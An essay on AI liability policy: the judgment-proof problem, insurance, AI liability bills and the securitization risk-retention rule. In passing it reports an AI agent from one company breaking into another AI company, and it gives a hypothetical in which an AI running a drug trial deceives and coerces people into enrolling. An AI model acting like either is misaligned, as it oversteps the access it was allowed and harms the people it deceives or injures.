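# Can AI developers hedge away liability and bonding requirements?

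## How liability, bonds and hedges work

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawyers, economists and legislators have proposed several ways to make these companies bear the cost of the harm their systems cause: liability in court, bonds, compulsory insurance, and financial stakes that the company may not sell. They expect a company that stands to lose money from an accident to work harder to prevent it. This can fail because companies have many ways to shift losses onto others, and a developer that shifted all of its exposure could comply with a requirement while taking no more care than before. Governments have imposed similar rules on banks, mine operators, oil drillers and nuclear utilities, some of them for decades, so there is a record of what firms do when they have to carry risk.

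### Why firms pay for harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. It compensates victims, but the economic case for it rests on how it changes behaviour before an accident. A developer that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while much of the possible damage would fall on people who never bought anything from it. Economists call such a cost an externality. In an interview for AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes the risks of training and deploying advanced AI as externalities. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that the main advantage of liability is that it addresses this problem directly.

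The problem is milder when a developer harms its own customers. Shavell (2005) observes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that customers who understand a product's risk will pay less for a riskier product, so the seller already has a reason to reduce the risk. Bystanders don't buy the product, so they have no such influence on the seller.

Courts apply one of two main liability rules. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to prove what a competent developer would have done. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could raise potential victims' own insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth to them.

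### Ways of putting money at risk

Liability alone makes a firm pay only after something has gone wrong, and only up to the amount the firm then has. Legislators can add requirements that apply earlier. The simplest is a minimum-asset rule, which bars a firm from an activity unless it owns at least a set amount. Compulsory insurance requires the firm to pay a yearly premium to an insurer, which pays the victims if a court finds the firm liable. The insurer may be an ordinary commercial company, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, or a captive insurer owned by the firm it insures.

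A surety bond resembles insurance, but the surety does not intend to bear the final loss. NCDOI's *Surety Bonds*, a guide from North Carolina's insurance department, describes three parties: a principal who owes an obligation, an obligee whom the bond protects, and a surety, usually an insurance company, which is responsible if the principal fails to perform. According to the insurer Nationwide, the principal often has to sign an agreement to repay the surety. The principal therefore keeps the risk for as long as it can repay, and the surety bears the risk that it can't. If a disaster bankrupts the principal, the right to repayment is worth little, and the surety is in much the same position as an insurer.

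That repayment agreement is an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another party's liability. Customers, parent companies and governments can give indemnities too.

Retained exposure is a share of possible losses that a rule requires a firm to keep. Such rules usually apply to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. A rule might require the lender to keep the first-loss piece, which absorbs losses before any other investor loses money.

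A hedge, the broadest of these categories, is any contract or position that pays a firm when a risk it carries turns into a loss. The party that promises to pay is the counterparty. Insurance is one kind of hedge, and a bet against the firm's own shares can be another. A catastrophe bond is a hedge that investors fund in advance. They buy a security, and if a defined disaster occurs, they lose their principal and the issuer keeps it to cover its loss. *KBRA Report Examines Growing Role of Catastrophe Bonds in Insurer Capital Strategy* (2026) describes how insurers use these bonds to move rare, severe risks, such as hurricanes and pandemics, to the capital markets.

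These contracts differ in who receives the payout, which is important for incentives. Compulsory liability insurance and surety bonds exist to pay people other than the firm that buys them, but a hedge that a firm's managers or owners arrange for themselves may leave victims no better off.

### The judgment-proof model

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages a court could hold it liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects the firm's incentives, and most later writing on the subject starts from that paper.

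Let x be the amount a firm spends on care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Let L be the harm an accident would cause and A the firm's assets. The cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·L

The firm, under strict liability and without insurance, faces a smaller sum, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has:

x + p(x)·min(A, L)

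Society does best if the firm keeps spending on care until another dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar, but the firm stops when another dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. If A is a quarter of L, the firm saves only 25 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents, so it stops too early.

For example, a developer might have $50 billion and a model with a 2% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A safety measure that costs $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 1%. Expected annual harm would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion, so society would gain $2 billion from spending $1 billion. But the developer's own expected loss would fall only from $1 billion (2% of $50 billion) to $0.5 billion, so it would not adopt the measure. The measure would be worth its cost to the developer only if it had at least $100 billion to lose.

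The same arithmetic distorts the decision whether to build the system at all. Without the measure, the developer counts only $1 billion of the $4 billion expected annual loss, so a project that brings in $2 billion a year looks profitable even though it costs society more than it yields. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

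Negligence does somewhat better here. If a court would regard the safety measure as due care, a developer that buys it avoids liability. The developer saves the whole $1 billion of expected loss and exactly breaks even on the purchase. Shavell proved in 1986 that, in general, a firm needs fewer assets to reach the efficient level of care under negligence than under strict liability.

The developer has less reason to pay for measures that limit the *size* of an accident. Suppose it could instead pay for a way to shut down a misbehaving system quickly, which would halve the harm to $100 billion but leave the probability at 2%. Society would again gain $2 billion, but the developer would gain nothing, because an accident would cost it $50 billion either way. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model for this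 kind of accident and find that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy.

Shavell assumes that care does not use up assets, but this simplification matters little. If the $1 billion came out of the developer's $50 billion, its expected cost would be about $10 million lower at a 1% probability of disaster, because creditors would take that money in a disaster anyway.

A more serious objection, from Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is that the model counts only the money a firm has today. It leaves out future profits, the privileges a firm would lose in bankruptcy, and everything its leaders care about besides money. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. On this view, the race for market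 share and the neglect of long-range safety research reduce care more than any shortage of assets does. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also doubts that liability much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, because they would respond by doing less rather than by doing it more safely.

These are reasons not to expect too much from the financial incentive, but it may still exist. Trout himself reports strong evidence for the judgment-proof effect from empirical studies of environmental liability.

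Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion liability, but that many of the startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic, he found, would depend on their investors' willingness to put in more money. He added that the startups' fortunes were volatile, and that they would probably end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. A large enough catastrophe would still exceed any company's means. For scale, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

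### What compulsory insurance and minimum assets change

The developer in the example will not buy insurance voluntarily. Without the safety measure, fairly priced cover for the full $200 billion would cost $4 billion a year but relieve the developer of an expected loss of only $1 billion. The other $3 billion would cover damages the developer would not otherwise pay. Shavell proved in 1986 that a firm that cares only about its average outcome will buy no cover if its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. Firms that dislike risk may buy it, but only if their assets exceed a certain level.

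A legal obligation changes this by an amount that depends on its terms. All figures are in billions of dollars a year and exclude the $1 billion price of the safety measure.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost without the measure | With the measure | Saving | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Full cover, premium follows observed safety | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
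| Full cover, flat premium | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | No |
| Insurer can pay only $10 billion, premium follows safety, developer's $50 billion still at risk | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

If a developer has full cover and a premium that follows safety, it pays for the whole expected harm each year, so it makes the choice that is best for society. If the premium is flat, the developer's conduct doesn't affect what it pays. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, and the result is worse than having no insurance. If a cheaper measure had the same effect for $0.3 billion, an uninsured developer would buy it to save $0.5 billion, but a developer with flat-rate cover would not. Shavell (1986) showed that compulsory full cover produces efficient care if insurers can observe care, and no care if they cannot.

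Insurers have ways to limit moral hazard. Trout lists deductibles, inspections, safety conditions in the policy, and refusal to pay when the policyholder has broken those conditions. A deductible is a form of retained exposure. If the developer had to pay the first $20 billion of any loss itself, the measure would save it $0.2 billion instead of nothing under a flat premium, but that is still well below what the measure costs.

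Insurance can also create a less familiar kind of moral hazard, which Shavell analysed in 2005. Someone with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $1 million would lose everything in an accident, even with $500,000 of cover. But if the premium is $30,000, they have only $170,000 left to lose, and so less incentive to take care.

The 2005 article compares compulsory insurance with minimum assets. A minimum keeps out the parties with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but also some whose activity is worth having. A $200 billion minimum would exclude the developer in the example even if its products were worth far more each year than the $3 billion combined cost of the safety measure and the remaining expected harm. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always below the harm. Firms with assets just under the harm already have almost the right incentives, so letting them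 in does almost no damage and allows the useful activity among them. In the example, a developer with $100 billion at stake would buy the safety measure.

If insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset minimum, because a firm can meet the insurance requirement by paying a premium and then behaves as if it owned the full required amount. If they can't, the asset minimum may work better, because it doesn't weaken the incentive to take care among the firms it allows to operate. When care is observable, Shavell's case for compulsory full coverage is stronger for firms than for individuals, because a firm can borrow against future earnings to pay the premium. He adds that firms can sometimes shield assets from liability, for example by placing a risky activity in a subsidiary.

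Some governments have instead banned liability insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper mentions the Soviet Union, which apparently feared that it would weaken deterrence. In the example, a ban would leave the developer where it began, with a saving of $0.5 billion and no reason to act.

### Passing on a loss without escaping the incentive

The fully insured developer whose premium depends on how much care it takes is more careful than the uninsured developer, even though its insurer bears the entire $200 billion loss. Transferring a loss therefore doesn't remove the incentive to take care unless the price of the transfer stops depending on what the firm does.

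A developer gains little from hedging against a $200 billion disaster, since its creditors would take the payout. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who faces a 10% chance of owing $50,000 raises his expected costs from $1,000 to $1,090 by buying $1,000 of cover. The developer's owners do have a motive to hedge, because they stand to lose their $50 billion and can arrange to receive a payout outside the company. If they buy a contract that pays $50 billion after a disaster in return for a fixed fee, the value of the safety measure to them falls from $0.5 billion to nothing. If the counterparty instead monitors the developer's conduct and sets the fee accordingly, adopting the measure cuts the fee from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, which restores the owners' original incentive. A firm facing a smaller loss that it could pay in full has the same choice to make about hedging on its own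 behalf.

A hedge can make a developer more careful only if it covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Compulsory insurance does this for the $150 billion that the developer could never have paid. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government indemnity based on the same principle, which would cover developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would have to take part, and their fees would rise and fall with the estimated risk.

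Developers can also pass losses on to their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, and examines the effect of a regulator moving part of an existing liability from those businesses to the provider. In the model, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its access fees to cover the liability it takes on and the two sides bargain over the same total cost as before. Adding new liability can raise investment, but it also makes the product less profitable, and investment falls if safety work can't reduce most of the added cost. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes. This limits how far it applies here, because buyers and sellers bargaining over a shared cost have no reason to consider harm to strangers that neither of them will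 pay for.

### The three tests

The worked example yields three tests for any arrangement that is supposed to make a developer careful.

The party named in a contract may not be the one that finally bears the loss. A surety pays first and then collects from the firm, and a captive insurer may be spending its owner's money. In the last row of the table, the developer loses $50 billion, the insurer loses $10 billion, and the victims bear $140 billion. Because the victims set no premium and sign no contract, nothing the developer pays reflects their share.

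**Does the price of passing on the risk fall when the firm takes more care?** The second and third rows of the table differ only in this. Whoever sets the price has to be able to see the firm's care and reward it soon enough to affect what the firm does. If investors fix a catastrophe bond's price at the sale, the developer gets no credit for a safety measure it adopts the next month. Premiums can also reward steps that reduce liability without reducing harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms then bury the findings of accident investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites signs that this has happened in cyber insurance.

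An insurer that prices safety perfectly but can pay only $10 billion adds just $0.1 billion to the developer's saving. Real insurers could not do much better. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion, which would bring the saving in the example to $0.7 billion, still less than the safety measure costs.

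## Proposals to make AI developers pay for harm

American states' frontier AI laws put very little of a developer's money at risk. In 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York enacted the RAISE Act. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum reported in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). All three are transparency laws, and none requires a developer to buy insurance, post a bond or hold a minimum of assets. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the $50 billion that the developer in the worked example owns.

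Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law did not create strict liability, according to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*, a guide to AI injury law.

Support for going further grew after July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. He argues that such cases fit an existing category in American tort law, ultrahazardous activity, which carries strict liability. That autumn several senators called for civil and criminal liability, as Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM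 Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a strict liability bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would owe damages for any catastrophic harm its model caused.

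Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries could add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so two accidents that killed 60 and 50 people within that period would qualify. Below these thresholds, victims would have only the claims existing law gives them.

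The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (a figure each state could change) and that develop or control a frontier model. It exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, universities and end users. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies the computing threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. Once a developer has crossed the threshold, the bill would therefore also cover its smaller models. A company that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing would not be covered.

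If one frontier developer trained a model and another fine-tuned it, a victim could collect the full damages from either, and whichever paid could then recover a share from the other. This protects victims when one of the two is bankrupt. Developers that release model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any model derived from those weights.

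The bill sets no cap on damages, but it doesn't require insurance, a bond or minimum assets, so in practice damages are limited to what the developer owns. The developer in the worked example would again have no reason to buy the safety measure. The institute's own summary describes failures too large for any insurer to cover, yet the bill makes no provision for a developer that can't cover them. The bill would still help where the developer can pay, because victims would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they can't see.

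A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Liability under this bill would not require a catastrophe, but it would again depend on whether the model was defective.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, also treats AI as a product, as does the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The AI LEAD Act covers far more companies and far smaller harms than the ARCH Act. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and its definition of harm includes death, injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and severe emotional distress.

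A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave careless warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is strict liability, but the claimant would still have to prove a defect, whereas the ARCH Act requires only that the model caused the catastrophe. To prove careless design, a claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which could be very hard when nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model. The bill makes this easier by letting a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

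The AI LEAD Act sets no cap on damages and requires no financial security. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could sue the deployer for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer could then claim the money back from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. The bill in effect moves the unpaid part of the loss from the victims to the developer's business customers.

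If customers could end up paying for a supplier's disaster, incentives might improve a little. They would have a reason to check whether the supplier is solvent, and to pay less for its model if it isn't. But a hospital or a small software firm would struggle to judge the safety of a frontier model, and a large enough accident would bankrupt it as well.

Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act. In August, the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override only conflicting state rules, so most state law would remain in force.

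The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, 2026, and Targeted News Service carried the announcement of a discussion draft on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such liability would address the externality directly. The Hugging Face breach seems to be the kind of case the bill is meant to cover. A terrorist's deliberate use of a model to build a weapon probably isn't, though that depends heavily on whose intention counts.

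Hashim and colleagues mention no cap on damages and no insurance requirement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The draft legislation would let states adopt stronger rules, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

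Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, from 2025, would make a developer strictly liable, however careful it had been, when its model injures someone who wasn't using it. This liability would apply only if a human who behaved as the model did would have committed negligence or an intentional tort.

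### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

These bills rely on the developer to pay for the largest disasters, which it can't afford. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after accidents small enough for the developer to pay for. His proposal would make developers strictly liable for harm from training and deploying advanced AI. If a system caused limited harm and the court found that the same failure could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe, it would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation.

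His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The injuries are limited, but the developer has released a system that will harm people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do much worse.

The court would estimate the catastrophic risk that the developer should have recognised when it trained and deployed the system. It would then spread the expected harm over the smaller accidents likely to come to court. Let q be the yearly probability of the catastrophe, H the harm it would cause, and n the expected number of smaller accidents a year. In the simplest case, where all the smaller accidents are alike, the punitive damages for each would be:

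q·H / n

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $50 billion expects to pay only $5 million of that, because it can't pay more than it has. If there is also a 10% chance each year of an accident like the clinical trial, the punitive damages for one would be $10 billion, which the developer can afford. It now expects to pay $1 billion a year, the full expected harm. A safety measure that halved both probabilities would save it $0.5 billion a year.

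It matters which accidents carry the damages. Suppose the developer finds a cheap patch that halves the number of clinical-trial accidents but does nothing about the underlying flaw. The correct award would rise to $20 billion, so the developer would gain nothing. If courts kept awarding $10 billion, the developer would save $0.5 billion a year by suppressing the warning signs. Weil would therefore put more of the damages on accidents for which the precautions that prevent them also reduce the catastrophic risk.

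The last part of the plan is compulsory insurance. The required cover would grow with the model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that couldn't get that cover couldn't deploy the model. The rarer smaller accidents are, the larger the award for one must be, and the harder it is to insure. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1% a year, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer owns and five times Trout's estimate of what commercial insurers could cover for one company. And if a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no smaller accident to punish.

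Existing law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop that condition for these cases. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If the trial participants' injuries came to $50 million, a $10 billion punitive award would be 200 times that. The Court has let judges consider harm that might have happened, which gives Weil's supporters an argument, but an award of this kind would go far beyond anything it has approved.

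Critics object that no court can tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 1,000 risk. In the example, that difference would raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion. Weil accepts that the risks would be difficult to estimate, but replies that any policy on catastrophic AI risk needs such estimates, including a regulator's decision about which models to allow. He adds that a jury could hear experts from both sides and consider evidence from an actual failure.

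This seems right but incomplete. A developer responds to the award it expects, so errors that vary from jury to jury matter less than a bias all juries share. Even a shared bias would leave the developer with some incentive. If every court put the risk ten times too low, the developer in the example would expect to pay $100 million a year, still 20 times the $5 million it counts without the rule. Overestimates are more worrying because a few could bankrupt a company whose model was worth having.

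A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, shares the premise. It calls for a developer to face consequences when limited harms suggest that a catastrophe was reasonably likely, even if a state attorney general cannot prove that the developer's safety plan was inadequate.

### The case against heavier liability

Opponents most often argue that liability slows innovation. LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This answers the objection if developers also collect the full benefit of what they build, but they usually don't. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to society, causes $2 billion a year of expected harm, and earns its developer $1.5 billion a year. Society is better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $0.5 billion a year and drop it. How often this happens depends on how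 much of AI's value goes to users and imitators. For the largest disasters, liability instead deters too little, because the developer never pays the full cost.

The ARCH Act does not cover companies that have never carried out a very large training run, but the AI LEAD Act has no such threshold. Under the AI LEAD Act, a start-up with ten employees would face the same rules as Google and would have to spread its legal costs over far fewer customers.

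Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and lead AI companies to compete with their customers. Both effects are plausible. A developer that has released its weights can't withdraw them or charge each user for the added risk, so five years of liability for other people's versions would be a strong reason not to release weights. And a developer that must pay for accidents in its customers' products may prefer to build those products itself, since it would control how they work and keep the revenue.

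Courts are also slow. The Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989, and the Supreme Court ruled on the punitive damages in 2008. By then, the jury's $5 billion award had been cut to about $500 million. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, a $10 billion payment due in 19 years is equivalent to paying about $1.6 billion today, unless the court adds interest. Developers racing to release the next model may discount the future more steeply.

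Ramakrishnan (2026, *Yale Journal on Regulation*) goes further, calling liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. Society relies on frontier developers to discover and understand their own models' risks, but a company may look less hard for dangers if its findings could later be used as evidence against it. This is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, where the victim doesn't need to show what the company knew. The objection also applies to Weil's plan, because his punitive damages depend on the risks a developer should have recognised. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or independent experts to check developers' work before release.

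### Safe harbours

Some proposals would offer developers a safe harbour in return for good conduct, protecting them from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* would require developers seeking this protection to describe how they assess and reduce the risk of critical harms, and whether outside parties check the results. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, as Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

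SB 3444 covers nearly the same disasters as the ARCH Act, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage, but has the opposite effect. It would protect a developer that had published its safety and transparency reports, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. In the worked example, the safety measure would save the developer nothing, instead of $0.5 billion, unless a court thought it reckless to go without the measure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act would similarly protect developers that disclose how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

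Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would get protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. If a private body neglected its job, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection.

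Ball's plan has advantages over the courts. Specialists would examine a developer before an accident and could update their standards within months, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. The plan could also influence judgment-proof developers, because a company that can't pay for a catastrophe may still care about losing its certificate. But the certifying bodies would compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and the threat of revocation works only if the government notices in time. A certified developer would also have little financial reason to guard against misuse beyond what the standards required.

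### Which proposals restrict hedging

No clause in the ARCH Act or the AI LEAD Act would stop a developer's owners or managers from hedging their own losses. Hashim and colleagues report no such clause in the SAFE AI Act, and neither Weil's plan nor Ball's depends on one. The restrictions that do exist concern contracts and corporate groups:

- **ARCH Act:** voids contracts that make anyone other than a frontier developer indemnify one. It also extends liability to parents and subsidiaries that share day-to-day control of AI development, but exempts passive investors, and nothing in it prevents a developer from paying out its assets as dividends.
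- **AI LEAD Act:** bars developers from using contracts to waive claims or unreasonably limit their liability. It places no restriction on insurance or restructuring.

The ARCH Act's indemnity clause may reach further than the institute intended. A liability insurance policy is a contract that requires someone other than the developer to indemnify the developer, so a court that read the clause literally could void the policy. A court might well read it more narrowly, because the bill's findings describe as a problem only contracts that shift liability onto other businesses. On the literal reading, victims would lose access to the insurer's money, but a shareholder could still legally bet against the developer's stock, because such a bet pays out when the share price falls and doesn't indemnify the developer.

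## The 5 percent retention rule for securitizations

The American rule on securitization requires firms that package loans for investors to keep 5% of the credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. It bans the firms from selling or hedging that share, while the AI bills barely address hedging.

In a securitization, a lender makes loans such as mortgages, and a sponsor (often the same bank) gathers them into a pool. The sponsor sells the pool to a trust or company that exists only to hold it, which pays for it by issuing securities in classes, or tranches. Losses on the loans use up the first-loss piece before they reach the next tranche, and they reach the senior tranche last. The lender gets its money back early and can lend it again, but has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Many people blamed this for the careless mortgage lending before the financial crisis.

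Congress responded with section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told regulators to make any "securitizer" retain at least 5% of the credit risk. The regulators issued a joint rule in December 2014, which took effect for home loans a year later and for everything else in December 2016. Under the Federal Reserve's version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Credit Risk Retention (Regulation RR)* (2023), a sponsor can hold either a vertical slice, which is 5% of every tranche, or a first-loss slice, which is the most junior securities, worth at least 5% of the whole deal's market value. It can also mix the two, for example by keeping 3% of every tranche and first-loss securities worth another 2%. The sponsor measures the percentage on the day the deal closes, so it doesn't have to add money if its stake later loses value.

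### What section 12 forbids

Section 12 of the rule contains the bans. The current text is in *Allocation of risk retention to an originator* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

A sponsor may not sell or transfer its required stake to anyone except a majority-owned affiliate, which must then obey the same restrictions. Section 11 also lets a sponsor sell part of the stake to a lender that made some of the loans. The lender must take at least 20% of the required amount, but no more than the share of the pool's loans that it made, and must pay for it in full. This moves some of the risk to the firm that decided whom to lend to, where it does the most to encourage careful lending.

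**Hedging.** The rule prohibits any contract or position that reduces the sponsor's exposure to the credit risk of the retained securities, or of the particular loans behind them, if its payments are materially related to that risk. A sponsor therefore can't buy insurance on the securities it retains or bet against the loans in its own pool. The entity that holds the loans also can't buy a hedge that protects the sponsor's retained securities.

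The ban also covers the sponsor's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the sponsor or is controlled by it. Owning 25% of any class of voting shares counts as control. The ban generally doesn't cover executives and smaller shareholders, so they could arrange a payout for themselves, as the developer's owners did in the worked example.

Sponsors may hedge against changes in interest rates and exchange rates, which don't depend on how carefully the loans were made. They may also take positions on a broad index that includes asset-backed securities, as long as no class of securities from the deal makes up more than 10% of the index. Securities from all the deals in which the sponsor must keep a stake may make up no more than 20% of it.

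Suppose a sponsor has a $50 million stake and buys protection on $50 million of an index in which its own deals have a 20% weight. If a recession cuts the value of the stake and everything in the index by 10%, the sponsor loses $5 million on the stake and the hedge pays $5 million. If the sponsor's careless lending cuts the value of only its own deals by 10%, it still loses $5 million on the stake, but the index falls by only 2% and the hedge pays $1 million. The sponsor can therefore hedge most of the risk outside its control while still bearing most of the risk from its own lending.

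This works less well if the sponsor buys more protection, which the clause doesn't limit. Protection on $250 million of the index would pay the full $5 million after the careless lending. But escaping the rule this way would be expensive, because the sponsor would pay premiums on all $250 million, most of which would be a bet against other firms' deals.

The percentage limits would be hard to apply to frontier AI. In an index of four equally weighted developers, each would make up 25%, and an accident at one would probably lower the share prices of the others.

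**Borrowing.** A sponsor may use its stake as collateral only if the lender has full recourse, meaning that the lender can pursue the borrower's other assets if the collateral falls short. Without this condition, a sponsor could use a loan as a hedge. It could borrow $40 million against a $50 million stake and, if the stake became worthless, hand it to the lender and keep the cash, losing $10 million instead of $50 million. However, an affiliate may do the borrowing, and the rule then requires recourse only to the affiliate. If the affiliate owns nothing except the stake, full recourse gives the lender little added protection.

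**Expiry.** For most deals, the bans on transfer and hedging last until the latest of three dates:

- two years after closing
- the date when borrowers have paid the loans down to 33% of their original balance
- the date when the securities have fallen to 33% of theirs

For pools made up entirely of home loans, the bans last at least five years and continue until the balance falls to 25%, but for no more than seven years. In commercial mortgages, where the minimum is also five years, regulators let holders sell after that because they expected the quality of the lending to be evident by then, so a holder of bad loans would have to sell at a low price. That reasoning holds only if defects come to light within the period.

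### Exempt loans

The largest gap in the rule is an exemption the regulators wrote into it, which lets a sponsor keep no share of a pool of qualified residential mortgages. The regulators gave this term the same meaning as "qualified mortgage" in consumer protection law, which requires the lender to check that the borrower can repay and excludes some risky features. In 2011 they had proposed to require a 20% down payment as well, but they dropped this.

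In GlobalCapital's *Risk retention exemption riles Barney Frank*, Frank, the congressman after whom the act is partly named, objected to the exemption, saying that selling off all the risk had done more harm in home lending than anywhere else. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, cites Floros and White, who question the definition because it ignores credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, although both predict default.

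The regulators also exempted securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies under government control. This exemption is easier to defend because the two companies already bear all the credit risk on the securities they guarantee. It covers about 60% of the commercial mortgage market that Furfine studied.

An exemption for safe loans can be much smaller than the one for home loans. Under the exemption for commercial mortgages, a typical office loan qualifies only if the building's income is at least 1.5 times the loan payments and the loan is no more than 65% of the property's value. Interest-only loans don't qualify. Furfine estimates that about 4% of the commercial mortgages without a Fannie or Freddie guarantee would qualify. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities*, by Agarwal, Ambrose and colleagues, cites a range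 of 3.6% to 15.6% for an earlier period. The home loan exemption was based on the same idea, but its standard was loose enough to remove much of the market from the rule.

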